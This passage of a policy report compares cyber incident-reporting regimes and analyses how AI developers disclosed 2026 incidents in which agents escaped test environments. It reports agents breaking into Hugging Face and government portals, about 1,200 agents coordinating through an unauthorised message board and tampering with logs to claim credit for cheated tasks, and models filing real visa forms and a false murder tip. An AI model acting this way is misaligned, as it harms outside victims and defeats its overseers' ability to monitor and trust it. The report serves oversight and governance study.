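| 2021 | 1,402,809 |
| 2022 | 1,391,457 |
| 2023 | 1,592,917 |
| 2024 | 2,041,360 |

The six-hour rule took effect in mid-2022, and that year's total was slightly lower than in 2021. The annual total then rose by 14% in 2023 and 28% in 2024. The biggest jump was in 2020, well before the rule.

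These totals are a poor measure of what companies report. The 2024 figure amounts to more than 5,500 incidents a day, and much of the total in these years consisted of vulnerable systems and network scans, many of which a CSIRT can detect without a report from the owner. The total would barely have changed if the rule had doubled the number of companies reporting serious break-ins, or if those companies had stopped reporting.

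There seems to be no well-known prosecution of a company for missing the six-hour deadline. Outsiders would have trouble checking, because the government exempted CERT-In from the freedom-of-information law in November 2023. CERT-In has made some visible use of its power to demand information. In autumn 2023, after Apple warned Indian opposition politicians that state-sponsored attackers might be targeting their phones, CERT-In opened an investigation and sent Apple a notice.

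Although India has the most forceful response team, it is giving a separate board the power to impose the heaviest fines for poor security. Under a new data protection law, the board will be able to fine a company up to 2.5 billion rupees for failing to protect personal data, 250 times the maximum under section 70B. Most of the law's duties begin in 2027.

### Reports from manufacturers

When an attacker exploits a flaw in an appliance, its manufacturer may know more than any victim. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an attacker tampering with its updates.

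A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Its final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. A single online platform sends the report to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a CSIRT, normally in the country where the manufacturer has its main base. That CSIRT passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but may delay sharing the details if spreading them would be dangerous.

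Market surveillance authorities enforce the act. They can order a company to fix or withdraw a product, and fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The CSIRT must give these authorities any reported information they need for their work. As in NIS2, reporting does not itself increase liability, but the facts in a report can still prompt an investigation. The authorities may not fine the smallest companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

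In an open letter in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, more than 50 security experts raised a different objection. They warned that dozens of government bodies would learn of flaws that had no patch yet, and that someone might leak the details or an intelligence service might use them. They wanted a ban on using the reports for spying or attacks. These risks would remain even if CSIRTs lost the power to fine.

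The duty had been in force for less than three months by early December, too little time to judge its effect. It may eventually allow a better comparison than NIS2 does. Germany plans to have BSI both receive the reports and police the market, whereas the Netherlands splits these jobs between its cyber centre and a separate inspectorate. Manufacturers in both countries have the same deadlines and face the same maximum fines. Researchers could check how often and how soon manufacturers in each country had reported flaws that became public by other routes.

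### Which differences come from design

Institutional design most clearly affects who learns of an incident and when. The NCSC heard about British incidents late because the 2018 rules sent reports to the regulator first. The Dutch portal avoids this delay while keeping the regulator and the response team separate. Reports can reach the response team quickly if it is merged with the regulator or if it is simply copied in.

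The number of reports is much harder to attribute. Germany received about 700 and Britain 103 over roughly the same period, but the two countries have different reporting thresholds and cover different numbers of companies. Within each country, changes in the law have coincided with more attacks. Official secrecy also limits the available data. Linklaters needed an order from the Information Commissioner to obtain basic figures, and the water inspectorate, citing national security, refused to tell Ali and Hicks even what types of attack had occurred.

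Fear of the agency's parent organisation may also be separate from fear of the agency's own powers. Dominioni and Hinkel, in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, drew on interviews and surveys with national teams from 12 countries in 2025. They found that lack of trust was a widespread problem, partly because of close ties to the defence sector. Yet they recommended a legal framework that strengthens the national team's authority to request information. But they studied cooperation between response teams, and a company with something to hide might see such a power differently.

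Companies in most of these countries have had little experience of being fined by an agency that also helps them. BSI, ACN and the CCB received much of their present authority only in 2024 or 2025, ANSSI has promised a period of patience, and CERT-In appears to leave its criminal penalties largely unused. Agencies with both roles can evidently keep receiving reports while they hold the power to punish. None of these countries has yet tested whether companies would stay as open after a series of large fines.

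## Who was told about the AI incidents of 2026, and when

AI safety bodies are newer than the national cyber agencies, and companies have had even less experience of reporting to them. Companies gained some in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at several developers got out of test environments and acted on other organisations' systems. Each developer had to decide whom to tell. This was unclear under American federal law, and the laws that did mention AI incidents were poorly suited to these ones.

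Four sets of incidents have enough public dates to compare. In June an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Models that Anthropic was testing sent visa applications to the US State Department and an invented murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test.

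### The dates

When only the month is known, the table counts from the earliest and latest possible days. "Late September" means the 21st to the 30th.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Victim told | Government told | Public told | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 7–13 July | By 21 July | Noticed the attack itself, by 16 July | EU AI Office, by September | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 3 from the last activity to Hugging Face's announcement, 8 to OpenAI's |
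| OpenAI and Medicare | June | August | September | September (same notice) | Late September | At least 63 from breach to notice, about 30 of them after discovery |
| Anthropic's visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | 8 October | 8 October (same notice) | 9 October | 130–160 to notice for the May form, 38–68 for the others |
| Anthropic's police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | Early October (same notice) | 9 October | 65–74 to discovery, 75–83 to notice |
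| Google's Gemini | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September | Nearly 60 to publication |

Hugging Face discovered the attack without help from OpenAI. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken in and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to a timeline by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The dates of the attack come from outside investigators, who concentrated on 7 to 13 July. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), describes this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* as the period "OpenAI defined as in-scope".

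In the Australian case, the victim learned of the breach from OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), the June breach was one of at least four involving Australian government websites, and OpenAI says it did not find out until August. The company then waited about a month before emailing the government. It says the agent did not compromise any private information.

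Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real visa form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, once in May and 19 times in August. Anthropic told the department on Thursday 8 October and published its own report the next day (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The department had not processed any of the applications.

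The same Anthropic report disclosed that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the case. The police marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

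The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But the model sent the tip on 18 July, a date also given in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and Anthropic notified the department in early October, more than ten weeks later.

Less is known about the Gemini incident than about the others. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about it, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

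### How much of the delay a deadline could remove

Most reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the notice forward by almost four weeks in Australia. In Philadelphia it would have saved at most about two weeks, because more than three-quarters of the delay came before Anthropic knew what its model had done.

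Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives the sequence for the police tip and notes that time was being counted from different starting points. A law can start its deadline at the event rather than at its discovery, but a company cannot report something it has not noticed. To shorten the time before discovery, someone has to make the company watch its agents more closely. Anthropic's remedy was cruder: it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

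Anthropic's model submitted a real visa application in May. If the company had noticed this and fixed the test, the 19 applications in August might never have happened. It is unclear when Anthropic first knew about the May application, so the fault could have been in its monitoring or in its response.

OpenAI identified itself eight days after the last of the Hugging Face activity, when the victim had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. It took about a month after discovery to notify Australia, where the victim had apparently noticed nothing. The difference is what one would expect if companies disclose sooner when outsiders are likely to find out anyway, but these are only two incidents at one company, and the Hugging Face attack was also larger and more urgent to clean up. OpenAI said it had waited to notify Australia because it wanted to finish its internal investigation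 first. It has since apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings.

### What other developers and response teams learned

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found three incidents, involving three outside organisations, and published them on 30 July, according to the news report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*.

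The review is the year's best evidence for a body that only shares information. OpenAI described a failure, and Anthropic looked for the same failure in its own systems and found it, without a regulator ordering the search. But no sharing body was involved, and Anthropic read about the incident when everyone else did. A confidential sharing centre could have helped only if OpenAI had told it about the incident before 21 July or given it technical details missing from the public post.

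National response teams learned from the same public posts. On 31 July, ten days after the first announcement, Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, published *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin summarising an update from OpenAI. The update said that the agents had affected more outside organisations and services than the company first reported, including customers of other AI infrastructure providers. A CSIRT would have wanted the names of those services at once so it could warn their customers, but the source of the attack was a company in another country that had no obligation to ThaiCERT.

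A CSIRT usually learns of an attack from the victim. In three of the five timelines in the table, however, the developer of the "attacking" system knew what had happened and the victim apparently did not. Rules that require victims to report would have produced no reports in those cases, because Services Australia, the State Department and the Philadelphia police had no reason to file one.

### California and Brussels

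The Hugging Face break-in passed through more kinds of public body than any other case. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, but GovAI reported that state officials said the break-in fell below the threshold in SB 53. Fischer and Presta think no escape so far has clearly met that threshold. They add that the New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition, so those states' shorter deadlines would not have helped.

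OpenAI notified the EU AI Office, and lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in fits the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the agents did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

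It is also unclear whether the Act covers tests. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that its research exemption excludes them, and according to ThaiCERT's bulletin, one of the models involved was experimental and unreleased. If the lawyers are right, a developer would have to report damage an agent did while working for a customer, but not the same damage done during a test.

OpenAI reported to a body that would soon be able to fine it, and it may not have been obliged to do so. This is weak evidence against the claim that companies avoid enforcers whenever they can. The public had known since 21 July whose agents carried out the break-in, so keeping quiet in Brussels would have hidden nothing. The break-in also happened about three weeks before the office's enforcement powers began.

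Accounts differ on what the office did next. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, said the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fischer and Presta also call it an investigation. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, used a different term in Dublin the same day, saying that the office had "sent Requests for Information" about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She had told the Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports both speeches and notes that the Dublin speech did not name the companies.

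"Request for information" is the more accurate description. A company that receives one has to answer questions, but the Commission has not accused it of anything. The office sent its first requests on 24 August. If those to OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, they were already seven weeks old when Euronews wrote about them in October.

The requests came after the office had received documents voluntarily and, according to Euronews, judged them insufficient. On 10 August, some members of the US Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, the security company, had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and whose job it was to review them. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, according to a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, so the members asked it again.

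The members of Congress could only repeat their question unless a committee was willing to issue a subpoena. The AI Office had stronger powers. The real test of those powers would be whether the companies gave it more complete answers the second time, which is not yet publicly known.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed independent account of the Hugging Face incident came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has no legal powers. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

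The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working separately, had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt writes that the agents had also tried to tamper with logs to get credit for tasks they had cheated on. Anyone investigating such incidents therefore cannot assume that an agent's own records are accurate.

OpenAI gave the investigators access, decided which week counted as the incident, and could remove information from what they published. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to rely on METR's word for that, and METR would need OpenAI's agreement to investigate the next incident.

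Six days is a short time for three people to study the behaviour of 1,200 agents. The Cyber Safety Review Board similarly lacked powers when it investigated Microsoft, but it was a public body and interviewed 20 organisations. METR and Redwood concentrated on the agents' behaviour at one company, which was reasonable for a brief visit but left less room for questions about management, such as who had approved the test and whether anyone had ignored a warning.

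OpenAI's own report was also voluntary, and a developer that reports voluntarily can choose what to leave out. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what the company still had not disclosed on the day its report appeared.

METR wants AI companies to keep systematic logs of cases in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Others doubt that METR should do such investigations. Critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and ask why they do not hire established incident-response firms, Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.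 An established firm would have more experience with break-ins but less with AI agents, and the developer would still be its client.

### A public inbox in Australia

OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox. By then, the company had already promised in its technical report of 26 August to centralise and strengthen its incident-response process. It also learned of the Australian breach in August.

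The government also had trouble handling the notice once it arrived. PM&C found that Australia's incident-management procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to identify an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications across government early on. The review calls for technical agencies to share information more closely with the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

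Someone at Services Australia could easily have judged the incident minor by a response team's usual standards. They would have read that an outside system had got into a statistics portal, that no private information had leaked and that the company responsible was being helpful. The incident was important because an AI agent had got into the portal without instructions to do so, but no form included a question about that.

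Other authorities needed to know too. After the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the Medicare breach public, the premier of New South Wales said that an OpenAI agent had also got into a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau. At least four government websites were involved, and a single national body receiving the reports could have connected the cases, much as the CSIRT did with the water company and the hospital.

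The Australian case weakens the argument that a body without powers is enough. OpenAI took a month to send an email even though no AI regulator could fine it. Its lawyers may have had other reasons for caution, since lawsuits and bad publicity were still possible. But OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation, and a promise of leniency would not have removed that reason. A legal deadline might have led it to report sooner, as might a named official it could phone.

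PM&C's review recommends persuasion as well as rules. It suggests exchanging staff with frontier AI developers and encouraging them to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage over them. Most of these companies are foreign, so Australia may find it easier to influence those with offices and plans in the country. OpenAI, for example, is a partner in a large data centre project in Sydney that still needed state approval in September.

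### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

The White House responded quickly to Anthropic's report on the visa forms and the police tip. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must immediately disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. According to Aydogan, the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement included no penalty for failing to comply and no means of enforcement.

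News reports called the demand mandatory, and companies may treat it that way. In September the White House had persuaded the leading developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI institute, though no law required it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had also just signed a White House accord promising controls and audits. A company that wants government contracts, or wants to avoid a quarrel with the president, has good reason to report.

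But the statement gives a company's lawyers little guidance. It says that the company must report, but doesn't settle who will receive the report in the long run or what they may do with it. It also offers no protection to companies that report candidly. A developer could therefore reasonably send the task force a short note and keep the fuller account to itself.

In mid-October the task force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. According to Hoefer, it is meant for laboratories to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The process did not exist when the four sets of incidents happened. Michael's department buys and uses AI, and has an interest in what the most capable models can do to other people's networks. Developers might be wary of telling a defence department about a new way for agents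 to break into systems, just as companies are wary of reporting software flaws to an intelligence agency. Nobody has shown that such wariness affected any report.

One day after news of Michael's appointment, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that lists ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISSI, the American testing centre, and the NSA is the country's signals intelligence agency. Under practices 8 to 10, which cover reporting, developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

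Developers now have two federal routes for reporting. The task force says developers must report incidents, and under the guidance they can voluntarily share incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. According to Hoefer, the task force is interested in all incidents involving advanced models, including cases where a person tricks a model into misbehaving, while the guidance covers models that cross a boundary by themselves. Many events will fall under both. None of the three agencies can fine a developer for what it reports, but the NSA is an intelligence agency.

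### What counts as a control incident

The guidance supplies definitions that were missing during the summer. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise either its operator's means of oversight or the limits, explicit or implied, that the operator has placed on the task. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take those actions. If a hacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the guidance does not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

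A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. An example might be an agent looking for a way out of its test environment and failing to find one.

In a control incident, an AI system causes the harm, whereas in a cyber incident a system or its information is the target. The harm from a control incident need not involve computers. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of an agent that moves physical machinery without authority or makes an unauthorised payment.

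The definition covers more of the summer's cases than the state laws did. The break-ins at Hugging Face, at the Medicare portal and at the three companies Gemini entered seem to be control incidents, and each was also a cyber incident for its victim. The visa forms were probably only a control incident, since the model used a public form and compromised no system. A CSIRT that responds only to cyber incidents would have no reason to hear about them.

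The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Whether the false tip broke an implied limit, and whether it was "significant", are matters of judgement. A company that would rather not report could argue that the tip broke no limit and was not significant. Under the guidance, companies should set their own criteria and severity scores in advance. It lists common severity scores as future work.

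The three agencies have also described control incidents inconsistently. Under the guidance, a control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. A press release by NSA (2026) on 20 October, four days after the guidance, refers to significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer relying on that wording might not report a case in which an agent got past its controls but staff caught it before it reached anything outside the company. The guidance should take priority, but a compliance officer may read only the shorter press release.

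The guidance also calls for developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which developer to contact, so such a channel would have been useful only after it found out.

The federal government can now receive reports of near misses, but it has not yet settled how other developers will learn from them. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants in May, before any of the summer's incidents became public. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which NIST published in November, lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

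### Reporting without protection

None of these cases tested protected reporting, because no developer had a channel that clearly offered it. Australia's limited-use rule came closest, but the government review's interest in a similar protection for AI developers suggests that officials did not think the rule clearly covered a company whose own agent had caused the breach. OpenAI also did not send its notice to either of the bodies that the rule covers.

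The American guidance is voluntary, so it cannot stop a court or regulator from using an incident report. Hoefer warns that a candid report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. Existing American protections cover warnings about cyber threats, but a model that files visa applications may not count as a cyber threat.

Under current American law, developers have less to fear from prosecutors than this might suggest. The main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally got into a computer without authority, and Fischer and Presta note that such a person is hard to identify when an agent acted by itself. Most of the known break-ins also exposed no personal data, so they did not trigger the usual breach laws. If companies reported late despite so little legal risk, protection from penalties would have removed only a small part of what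 held them back. Civil lawsuits and embarrassment are separate risks, which could matter to a company like Anthropic, which filed in October for a stock market listing.

Supporters of protected reporting can reply that the legal risk is about to grow. Australia plans penalties and is considering a new criminal offence, New York's law starts in January, and the AI Office can now fine developers. A developer that was fairly open in the summer of 2026, when it faced little legal risk, may become more guarded once it can be punished for what it admits. Researchers could compare the summer's disclosures with later reports to see how companies' behaviour changes.

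### Incidents that nobody has counted

The table includes only incidents that somebody made public. According to Johnson, many researchers at the frontier companies say hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. In an earlier report on frontier risks, METR documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies. These figures use different definitions, and the larger ones are guesses, so nobody can calculate what share of incidents the developers reported.

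Companies may not know about incidents either. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. An incident that the monitoring misses will not appear in any report, whatever deadlines, recipients or fines the law sets.

Anthropic's review of 141,000 runs shows how much a company's findings depend on what it looks for. The review searched for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, and it found three incidents, or about one in every 47,000 runs. By the time Anthropic announced the results on 30 July, one of its models had already filed a visa application and another had sent the false tip to Philadelphia. Anthropic did not detect the tip for about another two months.

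## Whether lessons from cyber response teams carry over to AI developers

Most of the evidence about incident-response teams comes from teams that help victims, serve many organisations and warn about flaws that others can fix. The situation with frontier AI developers often differs on all three points, which affects how well an incident-response team's powers, or lack of them, would suit an AI safety body.

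### When the company reporting is not the victim

The water company has to explain why it didn't read its alerts, but it was attacked and needs help. A developer whose agent has broken into another company's network needs much less help, because its systems may be working normally and it understands the model better than any CSIRT. The company it has to tell may also ask for compensation.

This raises the threshold for reporting in the earlier model. In the starting case, the water company reports if it thinks outsiders have at least a 15% chance of finding out. If a CSIRT's help is worth nothing to the developer, and the victim's claim adds $2 million both to the cost of reporting and to the cost of being caught, the developer reports only if it thinks that chance is at least 27%.

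If a regulator promised not to use a developer's report against it, the victim could still bring a claim. A law could cancel that claim, but the victim, a company that had done nothing wrong, would then bear the loss. Goodwill is therefore a weaker basis for reporting by developers than by cyber victims, and the case for a legal duty to report, with a penalty for silence, is stronger. The duty should include telling the victim, who may not have noticed the incident.

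The difference is one of degree. DigiNotar was the victim of a break-in that also endangered people who relied on its certificates, and a hospital that loses patients' records is accountable to those patients. Cyber law already covers companies that are both a victim and a source of harm to others, often by requiring them to notify the people they have exposed.

### A body with only a few companies to watch

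An AI body would find it harder than NASA to keep its sources anonymous, because it would have very few developers reporting to it, while NASA has thousands of pilots. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a trial exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. If the body told these four that "a developer" had caught its agents tampering with logs, each of the three not involved would know it was one of the others, and could probably work out which from a few technical details.

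Anonymity was one of the first remedies researchers proposed. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, described incident sharing as a collective action problem, because a developer that admits a failure damages its own reputation and cannot be sure that its rivals will admit theirs. They suggested letting developers report anonymously to a trusted third party until the law required sharing. Anonymous reporting could still work for the many companies that use AI, but for frontier developers, a legal limit on how others use the report would have to provide most of the protection that anonymity gives pilots.

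A single refusal also matters more among AI developers because there are fewer of them. A Dutch response team ignored by one of about 350 municipalities can still help the others. If one of four developers refuses to cooperate, an AI safety body lacks information about a quarter of them, perhaps including the one with the most capable model.

On the other hand, a body with so few companies to watch can inspect them all, unlike the German authority in Laube and Böhme's example, with its 40,000 audits. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Teams of that size at five developers would need 30 people. A government could hire that many, though they would be hard to recruit.

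The small number of AI developers is a strong reason to give a safety body the right to inspect them. A purely advisory body has no recourse if one of those few companies refuses to cooperate.

### Who holds the evidence

The break-in at the water company left traces on the appliance, at the internet provider and on other victims' networks. When an AI agent misbehaves, the fullest record is the transcript, a step-by-step log of what the model did, and often only the developer has it. The developer also holds the model, and an investigator would need it to repeat the test.

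Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which models also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. On 9 September Anthropic reported no further cases of similar severity. It discovered the false police tip later that month, so the search had either missed that run or ranked the tip as less serious.

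Preparing the transcripts for METR, which had no legal right to them, exposed a seven-month-old incident. That counts in favour of voluntary access. But nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the search or check how well Claude had judged transcripts of other Claude models.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran the test in which another incident occurred, so it had its own records of what happened. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time, so the institute helped to cause the incident it reported. A body that runs risky tests may itself sometimes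 need an outside investigator.

People who agree on what a model did may still disagree about why. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected them to the internet, and did not show misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers had not intended. According to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later backed away from that letter. Its September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems they broke into were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

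A CSIRT can often tell from the logs which flaw an attacker used, but working out why a model continued despite a warning sign may take many further tests on the model. A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer and the access they might need.

The best reason to let an AI safety body demand records and examine models is that developers control the evidence. This does not by itself justify fines, except for a company that refuses to comply with those demands.

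### What Anthropic's reviewers saw

METR's reviews of Anthropic offer a rare chance to compare what a developer publishes with what it shows outsiders in private. Anthropic has published two reports in 2026 on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) used some non-public material to review the part of the February report about models automating research. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

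Anthropic published a redacted version of its second *Risk Report* (2026) in August. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal version. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

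Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than the reviewers did. Critics of voluntary disclosure would expect the public version to give the more favorable impression. But the review covers only one section of one company's report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, and did neither.

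Anthropic removed much more from a later assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described this as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

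Anthropic's reason is credible, because rivals could benefit from details of how it automates research, and publishing them might speed up the work that worries safety researchers. That is a reason to keep the details from the public, but a government body with a duty of secrecy could still see them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for making more of the evidence public, because people cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on judgements they cannot examine.

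Anthropic has also disclosed things that make it look bad. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and agents that worked unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis that METR's embedded staff publish, though METR's November reports show that the company can still redact non-public information.

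The reviews are moderately good evidence for giving an official body the right to see unredacted records. They show that a developer's public account can leave out important information even when the company allows outside review, but they cannot show how much companies that don't allow it leave out.

### What other developers can do with a report

A hospital that reads the CSIRT's bulletin about the appliance can install the patch that afternoon. AI developers can respond just as directly to some incidents. OpenAI's announcement, for example, led Anthropic to check its own test runs for escapes.

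A report that one company's agents tampered with logs is harder for other developers to use. Their models were trained differently, and no patch will remove the behaviour. A developer can search its own transcripts, design tests for the same behaviour and watch its agents more closely, but this may take weeks and still leave it unsure whether its model would do the same. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them.

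Customers can sometimes act faster than rival developers. A bank that learns an agent has been getting around its limits can cut off the agent's access to payments the same day, even if no one understands the cause.

Short deadlines therefore suit the first notice, which lets victims and customers protect themselves. Other developers may learn more about a model's behaviour from a thorough account after two months than from a vague one after 24 hours. This moderately favours an investigator who can question staff and run tests, as air accident investigators do, over a team that mainly issues quick bulletins.

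### AI incidents that resemble ordinary cyber incidents

Many incidents at AI companies look much more like the water company's. If hackers steal a model's weights (the numbers a developer produces by training and needs to run the model), the developer is the victim. It needs help tracing the intruder, and other developers need to know promptly how the intruder got in, because a warning cannot undo the theft but could prevent another. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked two technical ways of protecting weights and other key components fourth and eighth among their priorities.

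A CSIRT can also handle an ordinary software flaw in an AI product, such as one that lets a stranger read other customers' conversations, as it would a flaw in any other program. When criminals misuse a model to write malicious software, the developer can tell its rivals which accounts and methods to block. The trust argument applies almost unchanged to all these cases, and it would be a mistake to send them to a body that developers approach only with their lawyers.

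Near misses also strengthen the case for protecting reports. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". An inspector who did not know about the gap would have needed luck to find it. Once Anthropic disclosed it, other developers could test their own filters for the same fault.

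Anthropic volunteered this without any promise of protection, so fear of penalties does not always stop a company from disclosing a problem. But Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety and may benefit from openness in a way that other companies would not. If a body fined the first company to admit such a gap, companies would probably report fewer of them.

### Antitrust limits on sharing between rivals

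Developers that exchange safety information are also competitors, and American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition. On 18 September, subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They say the companies reached it largely on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

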